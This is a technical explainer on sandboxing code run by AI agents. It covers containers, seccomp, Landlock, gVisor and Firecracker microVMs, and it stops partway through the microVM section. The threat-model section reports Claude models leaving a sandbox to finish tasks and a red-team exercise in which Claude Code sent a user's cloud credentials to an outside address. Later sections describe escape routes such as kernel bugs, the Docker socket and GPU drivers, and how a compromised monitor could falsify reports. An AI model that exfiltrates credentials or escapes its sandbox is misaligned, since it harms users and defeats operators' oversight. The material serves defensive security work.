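# Isolating untrusted code and AI agents: gVisor, microVMs, Kata Containers and monitors on separate processors

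## Untrusted code, containers and the shared kernel

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next tool or stop. The most useful tool is often a command line, where the model writes programs, installs packages and runs both faster than a person could review them. Sandboxing restricts such code to the files, devices and network addresses that an operator has granted. On servers, operators usually start with a container, which shares the host machine's operating system kernel. Two options confine code more strongly: gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start fast. Operators run microVMs directly or through Kata Containers, which makes a virtual machine behave like a container. Some newer designs also run the software that monitors the agent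 on a separate processor.

### Why operators treat an agent's code as hostile

Code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections in its environment, as OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox security* points out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three ways this access can lead to harm. A user can direct the agent to do something destructive, out of malice or carelessness. The model can do damage nobody asked for; Anthropic has seen its Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. An outsider can attack through the material the agent reads, typically by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or log so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

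Training considerably reduces the last risk. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, a model since superseded, in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. Their success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, and attackers can automate retries. Harmful instructions are even harder for the model to recognize when they come from its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Asking a person to approve each action does not remove the remaining risk either, since Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they saw.

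Security designers have responded by defending against bad code regardless of why it is bad. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers and treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) likewise assumes that the attacker chooses every tool call once an injection has succeeded. This approach is too pessimistic for the great majority of sessions, in which nothing goes wrong, but it removes the need to estimate how often the model misbehaves. A boundary strong enough to stop a deliberate attack will also stop an honest mistake of the same kind.

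In practice, many people still run coding agents without a sandbox, at least on personal machines. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, and fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and he treats the result as anecdotal.

A few terms make the rest easier to state. The *workload* is the agent's process, its tools and all the code it runs inside the sandbox. A *compromised workload* is one that runs arbitrary hostile code, whether the cause is prompt injection, a malicious package or the model's own behaviour. The *host* is the physical server's main processor together with the operating system on it, and many workloads usually share it. Hostile control can spread through four levels:

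1. **A process in the sandbox.** The attacker runs any code it likes, with the rights that the operator gave the agent.
2. **The sandbox's own kernel.** If the sandbox has a kernel to itself, the attacker now controls it, and every restriction that this kernel enforced is gone.
3. **The host.** The attacker controls the operating system underneath, and with it the ordinary means of watching or stopping any workload on the machine.
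4. **The processor or protected machine that runs the security monitor.** A security monitor is software that observes a workload and may block or stop it. Once the attacker has it, enforcement ends, and the most a defender can hope for is that older records survive.

Published designs stop at different points on this scale. Podala Narasimha trusts the server's kernel, subject to the strength of the chosen sandbox, so his guarantees begin from level 1. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. Only two are outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive level 2. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes level 3, with a host that may collude with the workload. It considers level 4 only for the integrity of audit records from before the monitor was compromised.

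### User mode, kernel mode and the system call

All four levels depend on the processor enforcing a distinction between *user mode* and *kernel mode*. In user mode, a program can do little more than calculate and use its own memory. If it tries to execute an instruction that would change the memory map or address a disk controller directly, the processor stops it and passes control to the kernel. The kernel runs in kernel mode, where those instructions work, while everything an agent writes runs in user mode. A program that needs anything outside its own memory must therefore request it from the kernel through a *system call*. Linux has more than three hundred system calls.

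When an agent's script opens the file `/work/notes.txt`, it calls a library function. The function puts the number of the "open" call into one processor register, and puts the flags for reading or writing and the memory address where the path begins into others. It then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode and makes it jump to an address the kernel fixed at start-up, so the script cannot control where it enters the kernel.

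The kernel saves the script's registers, looks up the call number in a table and runs the matching function. The function copies the path out of the script's memory and follows it one component at a time, from the root directory to `work` to `notes.txt`, checking at each step whether the user who owns the process has permission to continue. Code for that file system then locates the file, using a disk driver if the data is not already in memory. The kernel records the open file in a table that belongs to the process and returns a small integer, the *file descriptor*, that identifies it. The processor switches back to user mode and the script continues. To read the text, the script makes another system call with the descriptor as an argument.

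To answer the request, the kernel runs a lot of code with full privileges on input that the script chose. The code that an attacker can reach with such input is the kernel's *attack surface*. The *trusted computing base* is the wider set of all hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For an ordinary Linux process, it includes the processor, the firmware and the entire kernel, even the parts that the process never calls. Linux has little isolation between parts of the kernel, so a memory error in an obscure driver can overwrite data used by the file system or the permission checks.

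### How Linux assembles a container

A program such as Docker creates a Linux container by starting ordinary processes and using the kernel to apply several independent restrictions to them. Linux has no single object called a container.

**Namespaces** limit what a process sees. Each one gives its members a private version of some resource that is normally shared across the whole system, and changes to that version are visible only to members. The Linux man-pages give containers as one use of namespaces. Debian's copy of the manual lists eight types: mount points, process numbers, network devices and ports, user and group numbers, host names, message queues, clocks, and the root of the resource-control hierarchy. In the example above, the mount namespace determines which tree of files the path `/work/notes.txt` leads into, so a process in a container can look for the host's files by name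 and find nothing.

A namespace does not reduce the kernel code a process can reach. A process with an empty network namespace can still make networking system calls, and the kernel will run its networking code to answer them. User namespaces expose more kernel code, because they let an ordinary user act as administrator over the namespace's private resources and so reach functions once reserved for administrators. For this reason, Ubuntu 24.04 restricts the creation of user namespaces by default, and makers of agent sandboxes that depend on them have to tell users how to install an exception.

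**Control groups**, or cgroups, limit the resources a process can use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives cgroups and namespaces as the standard Linux examples of sandboxing. Podala Narasimha's sample configuration for an agent sandbox caps it at one processor core and one gibibyte of memory. Such limits keep a runaway program from using up resources that other programs need, but they don't restrict what it does with its own share. Deleting a directory or copying out a password takes very little processor time or memory.

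**Capabilities** divide the powers of root, the Linux administrator, into about forty separate permissions, such as configuring the network or loading new code into the kernel. A container runtime can start a process as root without most of them. Podala Narasimha's sample drops all of them and also runs the process as an ordinary user. The process can still do everything an ordinary user may do, including opening files, making connections and issuing most system calls.

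**Seccomp** limits which requests the kernel will accept. A process supplies a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at the start of every system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter can read the call's number and arguments, but if an argument is a memory address, it may not read the data stored there. This is because another thread could change that data after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. Since file paths are passed as memory addresses, a seccomp filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot allow `notes.txt` while blocking a file of passwords.

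According to the manual page that Debian distributes, child processes inherit seccomp filters, which stay in force when a process loads a new program. An unprivileged process must give up the ability to gain privileges before it can install a filter; otherwise it could run a privileged program under a filter designed to make it malfunction. Seccomp is the most direct way of shrinking the attack surface among the mechanisms discussed here, because a blocked call never reaches the code that would have handled it. Permitted calls still reach that code and any bugs in it, and the kernel's developers state that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

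**Landlock** covers the gap over file names. The kernel applies its rules after working out which file a path refers to, which avoids the difficulty with memory addresses. Landlock aims to restrict ambient rights, such as access to the whole file system or network, for a set of processes (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*), and it does not require administrator privileges. According to the Linux kernel documentation for version 7.2, Landlock can restrict creating, truncating and linking files, binding and connecting TCP and UDP sockets, and sending signals to processes outside the sandbox. Another edition of the documentation, also titled *Landlock*, adds permissions to use namespaces and capabilities.

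A Landlock policy can restrict only the actions on that list that the running kernel supports. The documentation recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program checks the kernel's Landlock version and applies whatever restrictions are available, so the same sandbox may be weaker on an older kernel. Landlock also runs inside the kernel, after the system call has arrived, so it can protect files from the workload but not the kernel itself.

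### The sandboxes inside coding agents

Container runtimes usually combine namespaces, cgroups, capabilities and seccomp. Makers of coding agents apply some of the same mechanisms to single commands on a developer's own machine, without a container image. On macOS they use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in equivalent. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor, a code editor with an agent, chose Seatbelt. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory, and Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run. Seatbelt dates from 2007 and Apple deprecated it in 2016, but the Chrome browser still depends on it. A Seatbelt profile applies to a command and all its descendants, and can restrict their system calls and allow or deny them access to particular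 files and directories.

On Linux, Cursor combines Landlock and seccomp directly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp with bubblewrap on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Bubblewrap is a small tool that builds namespaces for one command without administrator rights. Codex applies its sandbox by default, blocking network access and limiting writes to the project's directory. OpenAI's *Sandbox* adds that programs Codex launches, such as package managers and test runners, inherit the same limits. All of these products are weakest on Windows. OpenAI found no comparable utility there and built its own, while Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

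Claude Code has a similar sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, plus an optional seccomp filter that blocks local sockets. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and local servers that give the agent extra tools all run outside it. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless an administrator has configured it to stop instead. Anthropic describes the sandbox as reducing risk, not as a complete isolation boundary.

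These gaps matter more than the choice of mechanism, because a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that runs its tools inside a WebAssembly runtime, a confined environment for portable programs. The protection applies to tools that IronClaw calls directly, but not to those it reaches through a separate tool server.

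The makers' own figures measure how often agents interrupt their users, not how well the sandbox resists an attacker. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox, and Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often. Fewer prompts may well make people read the remaining ones more carefully.

### Why a container costs little and one kernel bug defeats it

A program in a container runs its instructions directly on the processor, and its system calls enter the same kernel by the same route as those of a program outside. The kernel already has to look up a file tree and check permissions for every process. A namespace points it to a different tree, and a seccomp filter adds a short calculation to each call. A container doesn't need a second operating system to be started or kept in memory.

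*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux process sandbox in which the kernel enforces the fixed part of the policy and a separate supervising process handles only run-time decisions. On the developers' workstation, the sandbox added about 5 milliseconds at start-up, and the Redis database ran as fast inside it as on the bare machine, within measurement noise. These are the developers' own results, for a tool lighter than a container. They list privileges, image management and start-up time among a container's drawbacks, so a container's overhead falls mostly before the program begins to run.

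Sharing the host's kernel makes containers lightweight, but it also weakens their isolation. Suppose the kernel code behind a permitted system call contains a memory error, and a compromised workload finds input that triggers it. The workload can then alter kernel memory, which holds the records of its namespaces, capabilities, resource limits, filters and Landlock rules. These restrictions can't confine a process that can rewrite them. Podala Narasimha writes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for escape. Of the four levels, a container lacks level 2, a kernel of its own, so the attacker goes directly from a process in the sandbox to the host, where every other workload is exposed too.

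Hardening a container makes an escape less likely but doesn't limit the damage if one succeeds. A strict seccomp filter and an empty set of capabilities reduce the number of bugs an attacker can reach, but the attacker needs only one. Some escapes don't require a bug. Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandboxed command with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host, because Docker carries out requests sent through that socket. Abdollahi and colleagues cite agents that have escaped from containers and virtual machines through both misconfiguration and faulty code.

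The kernel is arguably only part of the problem. Anthropic reports that seccomp, gVisor and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) have been dependable across its products, and that the component that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but declines to rank Seatbelt against them, because the ranking depends on the threat model. Both points are fair for an agent on one developer's laptop, where a careless network rule is probably a more immediate danger than a kernel bug. They are less persuasive for a server that runs code for many customers, or for an agent that can find kernel bugs itself.

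For those cases, designers have something other than the host's kernel handle the workload's system calls, or put the monitor where the host cannot access it. gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary user-mode program, which answers the workload's system calls and passes only a narrow set of requests to the host. MicroVMs and Kata Containers use hardware virtualization to give the workload its own complete kernel, so an attacker who compromises that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options for Claude Code, and OpenAI also advises developers to run such workloads in virtual machines. Designers can also move the security monitor to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The workload stays on the host, but the monitor can keep running after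 the host is compromised.

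## gVisor, a kernel in user space

gVisor gives each sandbox a kernel of its own without starting a virtual machine. Google released it as open source in 2018, and in 2026 the project began moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to gVisor's *Blog*. Operators install it as a container runtime named `runsc`, which takes the place of `runc`, the program Docker normally uses to start containers. They can keep their container images and management tools and change only the runtime.

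### The parts of gVisor

gVisor's user-space kernel is called the Sentry (unrelated to NVIDIA Sentry, an agent-monitoring product). gVisor's developers wrote it in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and it contains their own versions of Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems, signals and namespaces. The Sentry runs on the host as a process with very few rights, and the workload can treat it as a Linux kernel.

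When a program requests its own process number, for instance, the gVisor Sentry looks up the number in its own process table without calling the host. Other requests need the host's help. If a program is waiting for data from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry may call the host to suspend a thread until the data arrives. A program that requests the kernel's log gets invented start-up messages such as "Segmenting fault lines", so reading the log is a quick way to check that gVisor is running.

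A helper process called the Gofer handles files outside the sandbox. It runs on the host with slightly more privilege than the gVisor Sentry. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) traces the Gofer to Google's internal use of gVisor. Sandboxes there needed files from remote storage, but Google's engineers would not put the storage credentials inside a sandbox because they assumed an attacker might take it over. The Gofer held the credentials and fetched the files instead.

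The gVisor Sentry includes netstack, a complete network stack written in Go. Netstack builds and reads packets itself and exchanges them with a virtual network card, so the workload's socket calls do not reach the host's socket code. Operators who want more speed can switch to the host's network stack, but gVisor's developers (2020) warn that the Sentry must then use the host's socket interface, which is much larger than the packet interface and exposes more of the host to attack.

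Finally, a seccomp filter limits which system calls the gVisor Sentry can make to the host. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Sentry offered workloads 211 of the 319 system calls in Linux at the time, and needed only 55 host calls to provide them. An operator who filters an ordinary container has to work out which calls each workload needs, and must allow a risky call if the workload depends on it. gVisor avoids this problem because its filter always applies to the same program, the Sentry, whatever the workload does. Like any seccomp filter, it adds overhead to each permitted call (gVisor developers, 2024).

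### How gVisor intercepts a system call

gVisor has to catch the workload's system calls before the host's kernel carries them out, and it does so with a component called the platform. The original default platform used ptrace, a Linux facility for debuggers. The host stopped the workload at each system call and handed control to the gVisor Sentry, which did the work, put the result in the workload's registers and let it continue. This worked on almost any machine but was slow. gVisor no longer supports it, according to gVisor's *Platform Guide*.

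Systrap replaced ptrace as the default in mid-2023. It uses seccomp to catch system calls, where most sandboxes use seccomp to forbid them:

1. gVisor starts the workload's threads under a very restrictive seccomp filter and installs a small signal handler in them.
2. When a thread attempts a system call, the host's kernel runs the filter and sends the thread a signal instead of performing the call.
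3. The signal handler writes the request into memory that the thread shares with the gVisor Sentry.
4. The gVisor Sentry carries out the request and returns the result, and the thread continues.

*Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes a shortcut that avoids most of the signals. Many programs for x86 processors make a system call with a five-byte instruction that loads the call's number, followed by a two-byte instruction that makes the call. These seven bytes are just enough for a jump instruction. Once gVisor has seen the pair, it can overwrite it with a jump to code that writes the request into shared memory directly. The address in the jump encodes the call's number, so the number is not lost. ARM processors did not have this shortcut when Bogomolov wrote.

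The other supported platform uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The workload runs in the virtual machine's user mode, and the gVisor Sentry acts as both the guest kernel and the VMM, the program that creates the virtual machine. gVisor doesn't start a separate Linux guest or emulate disks or network cards. KVM is usually the fastest choice on a physical server. Inside a rented virtual machine, KVM needs nested virtualization, which is slower and unavailable on some clouds, so systrap is usually better there.

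Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents by reinforcement learning. According to *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026), the team chose gVisor partly because it runs well inside ordinary virtual machines, whereas microVMs would have required renting whole physical servers.

### Opening a file through gVisor

When an agent's script opens `/work/notes.txt` under systrap, the script's library prepares the system call as it would on plain Linux, but the request reaches the gVisor Sentry through shared memory. The Sentry looks up the system call number in its own table, copies the path out of the script's memory and follows it through its own file tree, checking permissions as it goes.

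The gVisor Sentry acts on its own copy of a system call's file path and never lets the original call continue into the host's kernel. Another thread in the workload therefore can't swap the path between the check and the use. Older sandboxes that used ptrace to inspect calls and then let them continue were open to such a swap.

If the path leads to a file system that gVisor keeps in memory, such as `/proc`, the Sentry can usually handle the request itself. But here `/work` is a host directory that the operator has made available. In the original design, the Sentry sent a message to the Gofer, which checked the request, opened the file and returned a file descriptor. According to Google Cloud, creating files and looking up their details also went through the Gofer, while reads and writes went directly to the host through the descriptor. The Sentry keeps the host's descriptor and gives the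 script a number from its own table.

Sending a message to another process for every `open` call is slow, and Ranjan argues that it gains little when the files are on the same machine. gVisor has used direct file access, or directfs, by default since 2023. The Gofer still prepares the container's file tree in a private mount namespace, but it passes the gVisor Sentry a descriptor for each mount point. The Sentry runs in an empty directory, so it has no host paths to traverse. To open `notes.txt`, it makes its own `open` call to the host, relative to the descriptor for `/work`.

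In Ranjan's tests, looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast. He warns against extrapolating from that test, which only performs these lookups. He reports that more realistic workloads took 12% less time and that Ruby's load time fell by 17%.

The change also exposed more of the host. The seccomp filter used to block the gVisor Sentry from opening any files, but now has to allow it. The filter still requires each open call to reject symbolic links, which could otherwise lead out of the tree. The gVisor Sentry also received two capabilities that override ordinary file permissions, because the Gofer had needed them for the same work. Ranjan accepts that gVisor now relies less on its filter and more on Linux's own file isolation, but maintains that the change does not compromise security. This seems too generous, because an attacker who controls the gVisor Sentry can now send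 requests to the host's path-lookup code that the old filter would have blocked.

Operators can turn directfs off, which lets gVisor run with a stricter filter and fewer capabilities. Dangerzone, a tool that converts suspicious documents into safe copies, did this because speed matters little for that task. Its developers had to restore directfs in October 2024 because disabling it caused a problem on Tails, a privacy-focused version of Linux, but they disabled it again in November (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, *Commit graph*, 2024).

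### What an attacker has to break

gVisor's guarantee is that no system call from the workload passes directly to the host's kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* sets out two rules behind it. The gVisor Sentry has its own implementation of every call it supports, and it may use only a small, listed set of host calls. The workload can still cause host calls indirectly, since reading a file on the host's disk eventually makes the gVisor Sentry read from that disk. But the workload does not choose the call's flags and arguments, which is what an attacker typically needs to exploit a kernel bug.

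An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in the gVisor Sentry and take control of it, then find a second flaw, in the host's kernel, that is reachable through the seccomp filter. According to gVisor's developers, the two kernels share no code, so one programming mistake is unlikely to make both vulnerable. On the four-level scale, gVisor supplies the level 2 that an ordinary container lacks, and its designers assume that this level may be compromised.

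An attacker who controls the gVisor Sentry gains access to every file, connection and credential that the operator placed in the sandbox, even if the host remains secure. For this reason, gVisor's developers advise operators to put different customers' workloads in different sandboxes. gVisor can also report a workload's activity for intrusion detection, but the Sentry observes this activity, so an attacker who controls it could presumably stop or falsify the reports.

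gVisor's developers follow several rules to make the Sentry hard to exploit. Go lets programmers bypass its memory protections, so they confine such code to files whose names end in `unsafe.go`, where reviewers can find it. They allow no C code in the Sentry and few outside libraries, and they test it continuously with random input. These measures remove many of the memory errors common in C kernels, but a programmer can still get a permission check wrong.

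The trusted computing base still includes the processor, the host's kernel and the software that starts containers. gVisor depends on the host's kernel to deliver signals, enforce seccomp, namespaces and cgroups, and handle the host calls gVisor still makes. A flaw in the software that starts containers could let a container start without gVisor.

An attacker who goes through system calls must break two kernels, but some other attacks on the host avoid this requirement because the workload's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor. *Security Model* gives the example of POPSS, a flaw in how kernels handled certain processor events. An attacker could exploit it by running native code, without any particular system call. gVisor also leaves it to the host's kernel and hardware to address side channels, which leak data through shared hardware.

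The *Security Model* page of gVisor's documentation states as a principle that the Sentry may not open new files on the host, but elsewhere makes an exception for directfs. Directfs is the default, so the exception applies to most installations.

### GPUs and the host's driver

Programs use NVIDIA graphics processors through a driver in the host's kernel. They open device files and send the driver requests called ioctls, whose meaning the driver defines. Reimplementing the driver in gVisor would be an enormous task, so the developers added nvproxy, a stand-in driver in gVisor's Sentry that provides the same device files and forwards the requests to the host's driver.

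According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, most programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, can run this way without modification. The project describes the overhead as negligible. NVIDIA changes the driver's interface between releases, so gVisor's *nvproxy.go* accepts only driver versions the developers know it supports.

The guarantee still technically holds, because the gVisor Sentry makes the host call rather than the workload. But it offers less protection here, because the workload still supplies most of the request's content, and the NVIDIA driver interprets it with full kernel privileges. An attacker could use a suitable flaw in the driver to get from level 1 to level 3 without any flaw in the gVisor Sentry. *GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's documentation for its hosted version of gVisor, states that gVisor does not mitigate all vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's driver,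 though it still protects against those in the Linux kernel.

Adding a GPU therefore adds the driver, the card and the card's firmware to the trusted computing base. gVisor's design proposal, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), also ruled out separating GPU workloads from each other beyond what the driver and hardware already do. Google Cloud tells customers not to let sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them. Many agents can do without a GPU in the sandbox, because their language model runs on another machine and the sandbox only executes tools.

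### Programs that notice the difference

If gVisor has not reimplemented a Linux feature, the workload can't use it. gVisor's *Applications* lists the main gaps:

- A workload cannot mount a disk that uses a common format such as ext4, although the host can mount the disk and share its files.
- Firewall rules work only in part, and most special hardware other than NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs does not work.
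- The workload cannot use KVM to start virtual machines of its own.
- gVisor disables io_uring, a newer Linux interface for fast input and output, by default.
- Programs in the sandbox can create cgroups, but gVisor does not enforce their limits. A runaway test can starve the agent that started it, even though the host's cgroup still protects other sandboxes.

These gaps are less serious than a count of missing system calls makes them look. Most of the missing calls are alternatives to supported ones, and common language libraries fall back to the supported calls automatically. Coverage is also growing, and in September 2026 the developers announced support for systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems. gVisor's compatibility list includes the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw.

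Tan and colleagues ran by far the largest test, which measured correctness rather than speed. They ran 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks for agents, using both `runc` and gVisor. At first, 86.78% passed under `runc` and 85.18% under gVisor. AI agents then read the logs and source code of cases that failed only under gVisor and proposed causes, and engineers reviewed the results. After more than ten fixes, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

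Some of the faults were small differences from Linux that had large effects. gVisor wrote back a field that Linux leaves unchanged in a system call that waits for activity on files and connections. This sent tmux, a terminal program that many agents use, into a loop that took up 96.6% of a processor core in every container. Another program failed because gVisor had not implemented a system call for copying part of a file.

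Other failures had little to do with gVisor. A build of the Thunderbird email app often failed in the sandbox because one task deleted a directory while another was still writing to it. The same build also failed in five of seven runs under `runc`. gVisor's slower system calls had made an existing timing error more likely to appear.

gVisor can't be more faithful to Linux than Linux is, so its slightly higher final score must partly reflect tests that pass or fail by chance. Lucky passes could also hide some remaining faults. On the smallest collection, where all 89 tasks passed under `runc`, gVisor passed 84 before the fixes and 87 after. Tan and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same tests that had revealed the bugs, and unfamiliar software would probably reveal more. Even so, the results are good evidence that gVisor can run most of the code that coding agents work with.

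### What the second kernel costs

Young and colleagues published the best-known study of gVisor's speed in 2019. They compared gVisor with `runc` and with programs running outside any container, on a server with two eight-core Intel processors and 128 GB of memory. To measure the delay from each part of gVisor separately, they built three versions of a simple system call that returns the time. The Sentry handled the first by itself, made a host call for the second and contacted the Gofer for the third. The table gives the average time per call in microseconds.

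| How the call was handled | KVM platform | ptrace platform |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor Sentry alone | 0.63 | 9.23 |
| gVisor Sentry and a host call | 5.96 | 9.71 |
| gVisor Sentry and the Gofer | 45.5 | 51.1 |

The same call took 0.29 microseconds under `runc`, so even gVisor's best case was 2.2 times slower. Opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds in gVisor and 2.40 under `runc`, making gVisor 216 times slower. For a file in gVisor's own in-memory file system, it was 12 times slower. Small reads were 11 times slower, but large reads came close to normal speed because each call moved more data.

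Memory allocation and networking slowed less. gVisor allocated memory at about 40% of the normal rate. It downloaded a 1 GB file at 34% of the normal speed on KVM and 54% on ptrace, while 1 MB downloads took about as long as usual. Starting and removing a container took 1.12 seconds with KVM and 1.01 seconds with `runc`. Importing Python modules from the host was usually two to four times slower, which matters for agents that start many short scripts.

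These results are now mainly of historical interest because gVisor has dropped ptrace, systrap did not exist in 2019, and a default installation no longer needs the Gofer to open each file, which caused the 216-fold slowdown. The networking code, netstack, has also changed how it reuses buffers, after Manning (2022) found, in *How we Eliminated 99% of gVisor Networking Memory Allocations*, that it was spending 20–30% of its processing time allocating and reclaiming memory. The 2019 study's explanation still applies, which is that gVisor slows a program according to how often it calls the kernel and has little effect on pure calculation. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes some of the remaining overhead to the design itself and some to code that is less mature than Linux's, including netstack, which still uses more processor time.

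Measurements from 2026 are less systematic. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes nine agents running at a healthcare technology company and puts gVisor's overhead at roughly 2–5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% for sequential file reads. Maiti considers the delay negligible because the agents waited 500–3,000 milliseconds for each reply from their language model. This is convincing for agents that mostly wait for a model, but less so for an agent compiling a large program, which spends much of its time on file operations.

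Disk tests need particular caution. Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, reported that gVisor ran the same disk test five to six times faster than `runc`, and found the result suspicious. gVisor ultimately relies on the host to reach the disk, so the test probably measured a difference in caching or set-up.

gVisor's developers have also worked on saving a running sandbox to disk and restoring it later, which could suit agents that sit idle between tasks. In their own tests, restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory from a slow disk now takes 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106. It takes 71 milliseconds if the host already has the saved data in memory.

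## Firecracker and other microVMs

A microVM gives each sandbox a real Linux kernel, so its developers don't have to reimplement Linux's system calls, as gVisor's did. The workload can use everything that kernel offers and may even take it over. KVM, the virtual machine monitor (VMM) and the processor's virtualization hardware are meant to confine the damage to the virtual machine.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote Firecracker, a VMM for microVMs, and released it as open source in December 2018. AWS built it for services such as Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand and receives more than 15 trillion calls a month, according to AWS (2026). In June 2026, AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which let developers run each user's or AI agent's code in its own microVM. To confine such code, Google offers gVisor, Microsoft uses small virtual machines on its Hyper-V hypervisor, and Cloudflare relies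 mainly on containers, according to InfoQ (2026).

### How the processor confines a guest kernel

Processors with virtualization support have an extra state, *guest mode*, which contains its own user mode and kernel mode. The guest kernel runs there directly on the processor. Most privileged instructions work as usual but affect only the virtual machine, and any that could affect the host pass control back to it. On Linux, a virtual machine runs as follows:

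1. The VMM sets aside some of its own memory, loads the guest kernel into it and registers it with KVM as the virtual machine's physical memory.
2. The VMM starts a thread for each virtual processor. Each thread makes a system call that tells KVM to run the guest.
3. KVM switches the processor to guest mode, and the guest kernel runs at full speed.
4. When the guest attempts a sensitive operation, such as writing to a device's control register, the processor saves the guest's state and returns control to KVM. This is a *VM exit*.
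5. KVM deals with some exits itself, for example by supplying a page of memory that the guest has not used before. If the exit concerns a device that the VMM emulates, KVM hands it to the VMM, which does the work and resumes the guest.

Memory needs a separate safeguard, because a kernel normally controls which physical memory each program can reach. It does this with page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel keeps its own page tables, but the processor translates their results again using a *second-level page table*, which KVM controls and the guest cannot read or change. Even if a compromised guest kernel rewrites its own page tables, it can reach only the memory that KVM has assigned to its virtual machine.

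When an agent's script opens `/work/notes.txt` in a microVM, the system call enters the guest kernel as it would on an ordinary computer. The guest kernel looks up the path and checks permissions without an exit to the host, so the host never receives the call. System calls in a microVM avoid the extra step that gVisor adds to each one. Most of a microVM's overhead comes from exits, which happen when the guest uses a disk or network card.

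### One disk write through a virtio queue

Early virtual machines imitated real disks and network cards, and almost every step of an operation caused an exit. Most VMMs now use virtio, a standard for devices that exist only in virtual machines. The guest's driver and the VMM exchange requests through queues in the guest's memory, and the driver can announce several requests with a single exit.

Suppose the agent's script adds a line to `notes.txt`:

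1. The guest kernel copies the line into its cache, and the script continues. Later, the guest's file system works out which blocks of the virtual disk have to change.
2. The guest's virtio driver describes the request in a few short records called descriptors. They give the memory address and length of a header, the data and an empty byte for the result. The header identifies the request as a write and gives its position on the disk.
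3. The driver adds the request to the queue and writes to the device's notification register. This write causes an exit, and KVM alerts the VMM.
4. The VMM reads the descriptors, checks that they point to the guest's own memory, and copies the data to the file on the host that serves as the virtual disk. It does this with an ordinary host system call.
5. The VMM fills in the result, marks the request as finished and has KVM send the guest an interrupt.

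A compromised guest kernel controls everything the VMM reads in the fourth step. If the VMM checks a length or address incorrectly, the guest might be able to read or overwrite the VMM's memory. Device emulation is therefore the part of a VMM whose code most needs to be short and carefully written.

Firecracker offers guests virtual disks instead of sharing host directories. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that they chose this design because file systems are large and complex, and a shared directory would let the guest reach much more of the host's code. With a virtual disk, the host handles reads and writes at numbered positions in one large file, and its file system never has to interpret the guest's file names, directories or permissions.

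A related device, *vsock*, uses the same kind of queue to carry messages between a program in the guest and one on the host. Each end has a machine number and a port, so the sandbox can receive commands and return results without a network card. The host program must still treat every message as potentially hostile. In 2020, AWS Lambda used ordinary network connections for this purpose. Agache and colleagues stress that the protocol matters for security because it separates AWS's shared control software from a single customer's code.

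### What Firecracker leaves out

AWS first isolated Lambda functions in containers and gave each customer separate virtual machines. Its engineers disliked having to choose between safety and compatibility when using containers. A typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 system calls, so a stricter seccomp filter would have broken customers' programs. A virtual machine removes this choice because the guest kernel can support every call without exposing the host kernel's version of it.

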